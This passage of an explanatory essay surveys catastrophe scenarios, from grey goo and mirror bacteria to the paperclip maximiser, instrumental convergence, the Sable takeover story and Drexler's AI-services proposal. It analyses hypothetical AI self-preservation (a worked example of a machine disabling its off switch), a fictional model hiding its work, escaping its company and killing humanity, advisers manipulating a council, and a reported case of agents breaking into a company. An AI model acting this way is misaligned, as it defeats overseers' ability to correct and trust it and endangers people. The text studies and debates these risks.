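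Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with self-replicating machines that forage for themselves, constant infrared monitoring of the Earth by satellite, and a long research programme on defences. He also thought such a machine was highly unlikely to come about purely by accident, because it would need a very elaborate design to digest every kind of living thing.

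Freitas's paper did not fully reassure other nanotechnology enthusiasts. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply from May 2000, points out that machines fighting each other at the atomic scale would come late in an arms race, probably after jet fighters made of diamond-like material and mass-produced nuclear weapons. The path to this technology might therefore not be safe even if every number in Freitas's paper were right. This seems to me to be a limit on what the paper can show, since the heat of a replicating swarm is irrelevant to a war that starts before anybody can build one.

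### Could anyone build such a machine?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought Drexler's assembler was impossible, and therefore grey goo was too. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he argued that an arm made of atoms would be too thick to work in the tiny space where a reaction takes place, and that atoms would stick to it instead of coming off where they should. Drexler answered that cells already build large molecules to precise instructions without such arms. When the two debated in print in 2003, Smalley replied that the machinery of cells works in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon.

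If Smalley was right, nobody will ever build a replicator out of diamond. Runaway copying would still be possible, because bacteria already copy themselves in water, but the danger would be more likely to come from biology than from engineering. Nobody has since built the kind of assembler Drexler described. This fits Smalley's view, but it could also mean that the work is very hard and few people have funded it.

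### Alarm and retreat

Grey goo reached a much larger public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together. He argued that the products of these technologies could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, and that a small group with the right knowledge might be able to make them. He wanted people to "relinquish" the most dangerous research. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits the essay with introducing many campaign groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety questions were answered.

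Freitas wrote his paper partly in response to this debate, but the defences he proposed did not satisfy Joy, who complained about them later that year. Freitas and Merkle argue that giving up the research would make the world more dangerous. They expect that a ban would fail and would hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. Whether they are right depends on how many people could do the work in secret. A ban is more likely to succeed if the research needs a large laboratory and years of visible effort.

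Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) added what Drexler had left out. Its swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people, according to University of Toronto Magazine. In 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, and he asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to look into the risks of nanotechnology. The following year he wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. They were more worried about ordinary nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into products and whose health effects were poorly understood.

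By then Drexler had changed his account. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that making things with atomic precision doesn't require free-living replicators. A factory can build the parts of a second factory, and the two can build two more, so production still grows exponentially. But each factory stays where it is and depends on prepared chemicals and outside instructions, so the growth stops if somebody cuts off the supply. A machine that had to find its own raw materials, carry its own instructions and survive outdoors would be harder to design and worse at making anything useful.

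Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, describes such a factory as a bulky box with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer. He says he sketched a worst case in 1986 because he feared that enthusiasm for nanotechnology's benefits would lead people to ignore its risks. He calls the scenario an "obsolete distraction" and regrets its catchy name, which he thinks attracted more attention than "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have. He later favoured separate, bounded tools in AI too.

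Drexler still held that no natural law forbids runaway replication, and he complained that scientists who wanted to distance themselves from grey goo had made false claims about what was possible. In 1986 he had warned of accidents, but by 2004 he thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology as they competed for wealth and military advantage. The Foresight Institute, which he founded, also describes accidents as apparently manageable and abuse as the far greater problem.

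The argument from usefulness is a good reason to doubt that grey goo would be made by accident, since a company has no reason to spend years on a machine that is worse than a factory, but it doesn't apply to somebody who wants to cause damage. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* makes this objection and concludes that people would need something like an immune system for the planet, able to find even small numbers of replicators that copy themselves quietly.

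### Mirror bacteria

Biologists now take a different self-copying hazard seriously. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves.

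They worry that immune systems, which recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, might respond too weakly to reversed molecules to stop an infection in people, animals or plants. The viruses and many of the predators that normally keep bacteria in check might fail for the same reason. Mirror bacteria would still need food, and much of what ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and a mirror bacterium that could photosynthesise would need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals.

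Grey goo never had this kind of support. Ordinary bacteria already feed and copy themselves, and the laws of chemistry apply almost identically to mirror-image bacteria, so nobody has to invent a new kind of machine. Chemists have already made mirror-image proteins, including enzymes that copy genetic material. The harm also has a specific mechanism, which researchers can partly test with mirror molecules that can't reproduce. Mirror bacteria could be disastrous without consuming the biosphere, because a persistent infection does its damage with very little material. Freitas's infrared satellites wouldn't help detect them, because a mirror bacterium would give off about as much heat as any other.

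The case is still uncertain, because nobody can release a mirror bacterium to test it, and some scientists doubt that one would find enough to eat or compete well outside a laboratory. "Confronting risks of mirror life" estimates that making one is at least a decade away and would take large investments, which gives people a chance to stop early. Its proposal is also much narrower than Joy's, as it leaves chemists free to make mirror molecules for medicines.

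In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, and researchers debated which earlier steps should also be off limits, such as making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats in its Doomsday Clock statement and said the international community still had no plan for it. Nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium, and the restraint remains largely voluntary.

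### Grey goo and the four assumptions

The grey goo scenario has no agent, because a replicator only follows its instructions. Once deliberate misuse becomes the main worry, the agent is the person who builds and releases the machines.

The grey goo story takes the assumption of opposed sides to an extreme, with the goo against everything alive. Nobody profits from the goo, and no human group has a reason to side with it, whereas the broker earns commission on unwanted trades. Misuse also changes this, because the attacker and the victim are both people, and each might have replicators.

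In the popular version, people lose control within hours or days. Freitas calculated that most designs would probably take months or years, although his grey dust would still leave little time to respond. There might also be no clear moment at which people lost control, because replicators could become too numerous to stop long before anyone noticed them, or still be few enough to destroy well after the first alarm.

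The story depends most on the assumption that the machine no longer needs people. Skynet has to find workers and power stations after its war, while the goo carries its factory with it and takes its fuel from whatever it lands on. The desktop factory that Drexler preferred in 2004 still needs people by design, since somebody has to keep filling it with chemicals. Researchers test AI models for the ability to copy themselves because software needs no chemicals, but it still needs computers that people build and power, whereas a mirror bacterium could copy itself without people supplying either.

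## The paperclip maximiser, a danger without hatred

Researchers of AI risk often offer the paperclip maximiser as an alternative to Skynet and grey goo. Like Skynet, and unlike grey goo, this machine makes plans, but it has no hostility towards people, whereas Skynet sets out to kill them. It would still turn the world into paperclips, as grey goo would turn it into more goo.

The paperclip maximiser takes up only a few lines of Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom lists ways a *superintelligence*, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, might differ from a person, including that it need not have human motives. It might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, or its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, Bostrom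 imagines well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing such a machine's goals, so that it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop any technology people can already foresee, and his main example was Drexler's molecular manufacturing. Drexler later pointed out that a factory is more useful than a free-living replicator, but this does not remove the danger in the paperclip story, where factories cover the Earth. Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because he thought somebody would probably build it sooner or later and that it could protect people from a war fought with nanotechnology.

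Norbert Wiener had given a similar warning in 1960, using Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". An apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't remember the spell that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water. Wiener advised anyone starting a machine they can't interrupt to be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

After several years of conference sessions and a book of opposing essays, Eden found in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that by the 2010s nearly all careful authors worried about indifferent machines rather than malicious ones. The LessWrong essay *But Why Would the AI Kill Us?* repeats Yudkowsky's summary that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but they are "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

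The paperclip maximiser must be more than indifferent to people to be a real danger. A very intelligent machine must be able to have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, the goal must give it reasons to resist people and take what they need, and people must be unable to stop it.

### Can a brilliant machine have a silly goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The thesis answers a common first reaction, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also see that paperclips are a silly thing to fill it with. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple machine may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent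 goal of becoming stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight headache on a Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wants. Similarly, Bostrom says that even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan very well without understanding them.

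The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute, partly because it is a weak claim. It implies that a paperclip maximiser is possible, but leaves open whether anyone is likely to build one. Bostrom also makes the stronger claim that a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values. This is plausible if somebody writes the goal down.

The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates goals from intelligence, but he finds this reassuring. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that people confuse the two because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both in humans. He thinks the paperclip story contradicts itself. It requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can outwit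 everybody but misunderstands a simple request.

Bostrom's defenders reply that the machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else, because knowing what people want is different from having that as a goal. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals allows for such a machine. His point about the engineers is stronger, since they do test their products and have good reasons not to sell one that might kill them.

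How much testing would help depends on where the goal comes from. In the 2003 paper, programmers design the goal, but the goals of a modern AI model emerge from training and nobody writes them down. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks present methods would lead to disaster, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "you don't get what you train for", and compared training to evolution. Evolution favoured people who liked the foods that kept them alive. The gap between what tasted good and what was healthy was small until people learned to manufacture food, and then it became large.

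It is possible to say exactly when a small gap stays small. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider a machine that picks whichever plan has the highest score *S*, while people would rate the same plans by a slightly different measure, *H*. Suppose the two measures never differ by more than ε on any plan. If *h* is the plan people would rate highest and *s* is the plan the machine picks, then

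*H*(*h*) ≤ *S*(*h*) + ε ≤ *S*(*s*) + ε ≤ *H*(*s*) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because no plan scores higher than *s*. People therefore lose at most 2ε by letting the machine choose. This guarantee depends on the two measures agreeing closely on every plan, but testing only shows that they agree on the plans somebody thought to test. A paperclip company's measure and its machine's may agree closely on how fast to run the factory but differ completely on dismantling the planet. A more capable machine is more likely to find a plan that nobody tested.

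### Why almost any goal is better served by staying on

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, used a chess-playing robot to show that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained that the robot would resist shutdown because it can't play good chess if it is off. He thought his nine-year-old nephew understood this, but members of his lecture audiences had stood up and shouted at him angrily about it.

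Bostrom generalised the argument and called it *instrumental convergence*. It could explain Skynet's resistance to shutdown without hatred. His list of widely useful aims includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, not because they feel an urge to file them.

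A small calculation shows how a machine can come to prefer staying on without anyone designing it to. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day for 100 days and is scored on the number it makes. After ten days its manager will decide whether to switch it off, with a 20% chance that she will. The machine could spend its first two days disabling the switch.

If the machine leaves the switch alone, it makes 10,000 clips for certain and another 90,000 with a probability of 80%, for an expected total of 82,000. If it disables the switch, it loses two days' work and makes 98,000. A machine that picks the higher number will disable the switch, although nothing in its score refers to survival. It would do the same at any chance of shutdown above about 2.2%, because the expected loss from a shutdown would then exceed the 2,000 clips it gives up to disable the switch.

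Small changes to the story can reverse the result:

| What changes | Expected clips or score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected clips or score if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82,000 | 98,000 |
| An identical machine takes over after any shutdown | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| The customer wants only 5,000 clips | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| There is a 20% chance that the manager catches the machine and scraps it before it makes anything | 82,000 | 78,400 |
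| The score includes full credit for clips lost to a shutdown | 100,000 | 98,000 |

Bostrom doubts that ordering only a small number of paperclips would work as a protection, though it looks like the simplest one. A machine that has to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count, gathering more resources for each round of checks. Each check makes success very slightly more certain, so the machine has a reason to continue unless checking has a drawback or it has something better to do.

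Giving credit for lost clips fails in a different way if the amount isn't exactly right. If the manager sets it above 90,000, the machine does best by making sure she switches it off, perhaps by frightening her. Omohundro had this sort of problem in mind when he wrote that simple proposals tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form. But he had seen no evidence that aligning a machine's goals with human values was extremely hard.

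Resources work in a similar way. Sienicki and Sienicki show that free extra options can never make an agent's best available plan worse, because the agent can ignore them. But real resources are not free, because they take time to obtain and taking them may lead people to fight back.

### How much follows from the off switch?

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) argues that the chess example is confused, because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves it searches. Pulling out a plug is not a move in chess, so the program would never consider it, however much computing power it had. This is true of chess programs, but Omohundro was describing a robot that acts in the world and can predict the effects of its actions. A coding agent that runs commands on a real computer is closer to that robot than to a chess program, because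 it can run commands that stop other programs.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, objects to the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and that a machine with no such history would have no such wish. In an online debate that year, Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He argued that if a person might switch the robot off and the robot can prevent it, preventing it is part of the best plan for getting the coffee. LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build such a robot without safeguards, and that engineers would correct its objective as problems appeared.

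By then they were arguing about engineers rather than machines. LeCun's point about evolution works against Skynet as most people picture it, but the paperclip machine in the table disables its off switch without any wish to dominate. His confidence in safeguards is harder to assess. Engineers have corrected many machines in this way and could do the same with AI, as long as the early failures are visible and small enough to survive.

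In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine how strong instrumental convergence is. He imagined choosing a superintelligent agent's desires at random and worked out which actions they would tend to favour. He found tendencies to leave less to chance, to preserve existing desires, and to choose actions that leave more choices for later. He found no such tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument from instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

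An agent choosing between two doors shows why later choices matter. The red door leads to a single outcome, and the blue door leads to a room where the agent can pick one of two others. If the agent ranks the three outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the blue door two times out of three. A defender of Bostrom can say that a machine left running usually has more choices ahead of it than one that is off, so a machine that tends to keep its options open also tends to stay on. But the strength of that tendency depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes and on the machine's desires being random. Companies try hard to train their models towards some goals and away from others.

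In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of the result about options, for environments with certain symmetries. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that theorems like this don't show that AI systems will take power from humanity. He has also complained that the phrase "instrumental convergence" covers claims of very different strength. One is that more power would help with most goals. A stronger claim is that most agents will pursue power, and a much stronger one is that they will pursue it until humanity permanently loses control.

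These claims differ. A stolen fortune would help most people with most of their plans, but few steal, partly because they think it is wrong and partly because thieves get caught. In the table, a 20% chance of getting caught was enough to make the machine leave the switch alone.

Defenders reply that a superintelligence would have no conscience unless somebody gave it one, and wouldn't expect to be caught. If so, we can learn little from a weak machine's good behaviour about how a strong one with the same goal would behave. Bostrom describes a machine that cooperates with people because this lets it calculate more digits of pi. Once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Thorstad's biggest claim therefore holds only if the machine can win, which the off-switch argument doesn't show.

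Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, treat power-seeking as conditional. Calculations like the one in the table show only which plan would score higher under a given goal, not whether a trained model has that goal, makes the comparison or has any means of affecting the switch. Even a model trained with a reward may not pursue that reward once people start using it. Sienicki and Sienicki want evidence about a particular system's behaviour, its abilities and the safeguards around it before concluding that it will resist its operators.

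Omohundro could accept most of this. In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), he defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The main disagreement is that he assumes a sufficiently advanced system will have the tendency until somebody removes it, while Sienicki and Sienicki want somebody to demonstrate it first. Their approach is better for judging an existing system, which people can examine. Waiting for a demonstration could be dangerous with a much more capable system that nobody has built. Experiments in which AI models resisted replacement give some evidence about systems between these two cases, though researchers disagree about what it means.

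### Would people really lose?

In 2003 Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, and that it could kill its opponents, change their minds or block whatever they tried. He thought that even a machine confined to an isolated computer, with only a text screen, might persuade its keepers to release it. As "preliminary experimental evidence", he cited a role-playing game in which Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to persuade another person to let him out. Yudkowsky reported that he had succeeded but kept the conversations secret. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, though it does count against anyone who is certain they could never be persuaded.

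Sienicki and Sienicki answer that intelligence alone does not give a machine power. It also needs resources, permission to act or a way round it, and usually the cooperation of people and other systems. A brilliant model whose advice nobody follows may do less damage than a mediocre one that runs a power grid. Bostrom himself accepts that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent without efficient technology, and that competitors as strong as the agent may already own everything.

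Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a game of chess against a top program. An amateur can't predict the program's moves but can safely predict that it will win. The analogy explains why a critic can't refute the danger just by asking exactly how the machine would win. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a new AI system starts with whatever its owners have given it. How quickly it could gain the other resources it would need depends on factories, laboratories and computer security, so a general argument about goals can't settle it.

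### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest recent case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. They argue that developers grow AI through training instead of designing it, so its goals will come out strange even if no programmer asks for something as foolish as paperclips, and that a superintelligence with strange goals would defeat us.

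The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It* tells the story of Sable, a model built by a company called Galvanic. Sable works better the more machines it runs on, and its many copies share their memories. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, explains that the book compares the copies to 200,000 brains with common memories rather than 200,000 people talking. Sable does most of its thinking in long lists of numbers instead of English, which makes its reasoning hard to monitor. It hides what it is doing, gets a copy of itself out of the company, makes money and finds human helpers. Later it releases a disease that leaves people more dependent on AI. In the end everyone is dead and Sable spreads into space.

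The story "isn't a prediction", according to the book's online *Resources for Part II*. Its many details make it unlikely as a whole, a point Yudkowsky had made about science fiction in 2007. *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that the story is set close to the present because that made it easier to write. It also gives other ways the story could begin. AI progress might stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or it might continue slowly, with people patching each problem, until one day the world's AI systems could push humanity aside if they worked together.

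Sable shows how the book's abstract arguments could fit together in a single case. One story can't establish the authors' main claim, that nearly all paths lead to the same end. They admit that a hundred stories would be more convincing, and say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They suggest that unpersuaded readers try writing a detailed story of their own, and add that optimistic versions usually make the AI too easy to align or too weak. This is a good exercise, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether AI is easy to align and how powerful it would be.

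*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the book relies on vague theory, parables and the Sable story where readers would expect evidence. The charge is a little unfair to Sable, since the authors don't offer the story as evidence. It is stronger against the claim that every path ends in disaster. If fast progress, slow progress and a long stall are all compatible with disaster, we can't use the speed of progress to judge whether the authors are right. Other parts of the argument are easier to test, such as whether training really produces goals that nobody intended.

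### Do computers want anything?

In *Computers Don't Want*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) disputes an early step in the book's argument. He has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but he sees no reason to credit a computer with preferences when it only follows simple instructions. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can work out from a program's code what the program will do, so our failure to understand a program is normal and doesn't suggest that it has desires. Fortnow worries more about how people will use AI, through malice or misplaced trust. An article in *Communications of the ACM* makes the same objection to crediting computers with desires, pointing out that when a printer produces one blank page after another, nobody concludes that it is determined to consume all the paper in the building.

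In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they reject the idea that AI systems would take revenge for years of unpaid work, because it treats a machine like a person.

The printer fails this test because it stops when someone takes away its paper. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, instead looks for another way to win when an opponent blocks its plan. Wanting in this sense also comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting* compares thermostats with wasps, which can handle many more kinds of problem and sometimes seem to learn from experience.

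When Fortnow says that goal-oriented behaviour is a property of an AI's training, he concedes most of what the paperclip argument needs. A commenter under his post asks what human brains do that is so different from computation. Fortnow's objection is stronger if it is about how far the behaviour extends. AlphaGo steers only towards winning its game. A language model may get past every obstacle in a programming task and have no aim once the task is over. A machine that turned the Earth into factories would need a goal that lasted across tasks and applied to the whole world. Longer tasks and lasting memory would bring machines closer to that, but they wouldn't guarantee a single goal.

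### An agent that still needs steel

The paperclip story requires a single agent that keeps the same goal. Skynet's military background explains its power even if its motives are muddled, but the maximiser is defined almost entirely by its goal. This makes it a clear example, and also an easy one to avoid if Drexler is right that people can get the benefits of advanced AI from many limited services.

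The machine in the story is in conflict with people even though it doesn't hate them, because both need the same matter and because people might interfere. Bostrom accepts that cooperating with people could be the machine's best plan for a while. He also warned in 2003 that the makers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, which would put some people on its side. Some writers say that companies already behave like paperclip maximisers, and companies also have people on their side, namely their shareholders.

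Bostrom expected AI to go from roughly human level to superintelligence in perhaps days rather than years. The argument doesn't depend on this speed, as Yudkowsky and Soares's slow version shows. Machines could improve gradually for decades, then suddenly change their behaviour once they were strong enough to win. People watching only their behaviour would notice nothing before then.

The machine has to stop depending on people before it can turn them and their farmland into factories. The machine in the table disables its switch in two days but still needs people to deliver its wire. In Bostrom's account, molecular manufacturing removes this dependence, so Richard Smalley's doubts about Drexler's assembler also count against the fastest version of the paperclip story. Ordinary robots might do the same work more slowly, once people had built enough of them to run the mines and power stations.

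## Drexler's proposal: AI services in place of one agent

The paperclip maximiser can do almost anything, and everything it does serves one lasting goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people can have AI this capable without giving it such a goal. He expected very capable AI to arrive as a growing collection of *services*, systems that each perform a task for a client. He wrote this while working alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Slate Star Codex, *Book Review*, 2019).

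One of Drexler's examples is a translation system, which takes in one text and puts out another. It might translate better if it knew more history, psychology and chemistry than any person, but it would use this knowledge only to translate the text it was given. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports Drexler's point, because it allows a highly intelligent system to have a goal as small as translating a page. Gathering resources or protecting itself would only slow such a system down.

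Drexler thinks people find this hard to picture because they model AI on human minds, in which learning and acting happen together. An expert who could no longer form new memories would still be an expert, and engineers often release AI systems in roughly that state, fixed after training and no longer learning from what they do. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his thinking.

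Drexler argues that developing new AI services is itself a service. AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training methods and testing products. If AI can take over human tasks one by one, it can take over these, and the research speeds up. No single system has to do all of them or alter itself. In the usual story of runaway progress, by contrast, one machine rewrites itself, becomes better at doing so, and soon surpasses people. By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better neural network designs, though people still had to define the set of possible designs.

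Drexler replaces the single agent with AI services, but he accepts that progress might still become explosively fast. He warns that crime, accidents and economic disruption may arrive sooner than people expect.

### A power station, planned twice

Drexler discusses engineering design in general terms, but a power station can serve as an example. Suppose a regional council needs 500 megawatts of reliable electricity within eight years. It could give the whole job to one agent and score the agent on the electricity the region receives. The agent would choose a site, buy the land, design the station, get the permits, hire the builders and run the turbines.

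This agent would have money, contacts and a plan for eight years. A planning hearing could ruin the plan, and so could a councillor who talks about cancelling the contract. Even without disliking the councillor, the agent could find that the plan goes better if she hears less about the cooling water. The off-switch calculation for the paperclip machine applies here too, but this agent has more time and more ways to interfere.

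Under Drexler's scheme, the council would deal with separate systems. One asks the council what it wants, and another turns the answers into technical specifications. Several design systems generate candidates, and simulators test them. Other systems look for faults, or predict what people would object to, such as warm water in a trout river. The council receives a short list with the costs, benefits and risks of each station, and chooses one. Further systems then schedule the building work and control the turbines. The design systems get the same score whether the station opens or the council cancels the contract.

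Drexler accepts that AI systems should act without human approval of each action where speed matters, as in missile defence or fast trading. A turbine controller is a similar case. Strategic choices usually leave more time, and he argues that a system able to make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options. A leader in a hurry could scan the list and make "a quick, gut choice". This would give the leader little control, just as a councillor who picks one of three designs in a minute relies on whatever system excluded the other designs.

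Systems that only give advice can also manipulate the people they advise, and Drexler explains when they would gain by it. Suppose a design is worth *V* to the region if the council builds it and nothing otherwise, and the council accepts it with probability *p*. An adviser that engineers score on results does best by maximising *p* × *V*, so it gains from anything that makes the council say yes. If they score it instead on what would happen *if* the council accepted, only *V* counts. Some invented numbers show the difference:

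| Proposal | *V* | *p* | Score on results | Score on results if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better design, honest description | 100 | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| Better design, risks played down | 100 | 90% | 90 | 100 |
| Worse design, honest description | 80 | 80% | 64 | 80 |

Playing down the risks nearly doubles the score on results but doesn't raise the score in the last column. Even an honest adviser would recommend the worse design if it were scored on results, because the council is more likely to accept that design.

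The remedy depends on measuring *V* accurately. If developers measure only the council's satisfaction or the number of councils that buy the adviser, they again reward persuasion. Drexler concedes that competition may favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them, as it already does with news.

### The parallel with grey goo

In 2004 Drexler kept the idea of machines that could manufacture almost anything but dropped the free-living replicator. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the model has a similar relationship to the self-improving superintelligence. In both cases Drexler separates a capability from the autonomy that the story attaches to it. Factories can build factories, and AI services can help build AI services, without any single machine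 being self-sufficient.

Drexler did not claim in either case that the dangerous version was impossible. In 2019 he wrote that advanced services would make autonomous agents easier to build, and that somebody would probably build them unless others prevented it. He hoped that people would by then have equally capable AI for security and advice.

The parallel is weaker when it comes to usefulness, because customers have no use for a foraging replicator but may want an agent that can do a job unsupervised.

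### The case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools, which are systems that only classify, predict or advise and leave every action to people. Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent as well as more profitable, because a system that acts for itself can also learn how to learn.

Language models are partial evidence against the claim about intelligence, because they get much of their knowledge without acting in the world. They get it from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. But the claim about profit doesn't depend on where the knowledge comes from, since a firm that has to pay someone to approve each step has a reason to let the system act without approval.

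*Tools want to become agents* argues briefly that a planning tool might even recommend the change itself. The best plan makes good use of everything the tool's owner has, and the most capable of those resources may be the tool. So the best plan for the power station may be to put the planning system in charge of it.

Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Some tasks are also hard to divide among services. Ngo had to keep Drexler's ideas as a whole in mind while writing his comments, and he couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote them. Similarly, a system that moves the turbine hall to spare the river has to understand why the council cares about the river. Another service could pass on the reason as text, but a narrow system might not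 be able to use it.

Ngo also expects people to drop out of the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI suggests or how another carries it out, the firm has no reason to keep her. It may then be left with a single combined system given an order such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

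Even if services come first, Ngo would concentrate technical research on agents, though he is less sure of this. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 points removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths. This argument holds only if agents are the larger risk, which is much of what he and Drexler disagree about.

### Can a network of services act like an agent?

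Drexler denies that a group of capable systems must behave like one agent. In decision theory, a rational agent acts as if it gave every outcome a numerical value and chose the action with the highest expected value. A group of such agents may make choices that no consistent set of values can explain. A voting puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century shows how this can happen.

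Suppose three systems vote on the council's short list. One ranks the options by cost and puts gas first, then solar, then nuclear. Another ranks them by health and puts solar first, then nuclear, then gas. The third ranks them by land use and puts nuclear first, then gas, then solar. Gas beats solar, solar beats nuclear, and nuclear beats gas, each by two votes to one. No set of scores for the three options could produce these results, because gas would have to score higher than itself.

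Drexler is right about the mathematics, but a group without a consistent goal can still give great power to one member. If a coordinating system has the group vote on two options at a time, it can get any result by choosing the order. To get a gas power plant, it first holds a vote between solar and nuclear, which solar wins, and then one between solar and gas, which gas wins.

Ngo worries about an overseer that combines other services to do new tasks. It would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow a plan for years, so training it could produce the kind of agent that the division into services was meant to avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too. The question would then be whether the divided version could compete.

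Drexler would make collusion harder by using fixed, diverse systems that can't negotiate or adapt to one another. He accepts that linked services could still develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he calls for more research on when this happens. The worry is no longer only theoretical. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test acted together to break into the AI company Hugging Face.

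### What developers have built

According to Ngo's summary, Drexler expected little demand for unified AI that carries out large tasks by itself. Customers now buy agents that write and run software for long stretches without a person approving each step. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book, that AI companies are trying to make AI more like an agent because their users want it. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning against superintelligence, but the companies make the same claim in their advertising.

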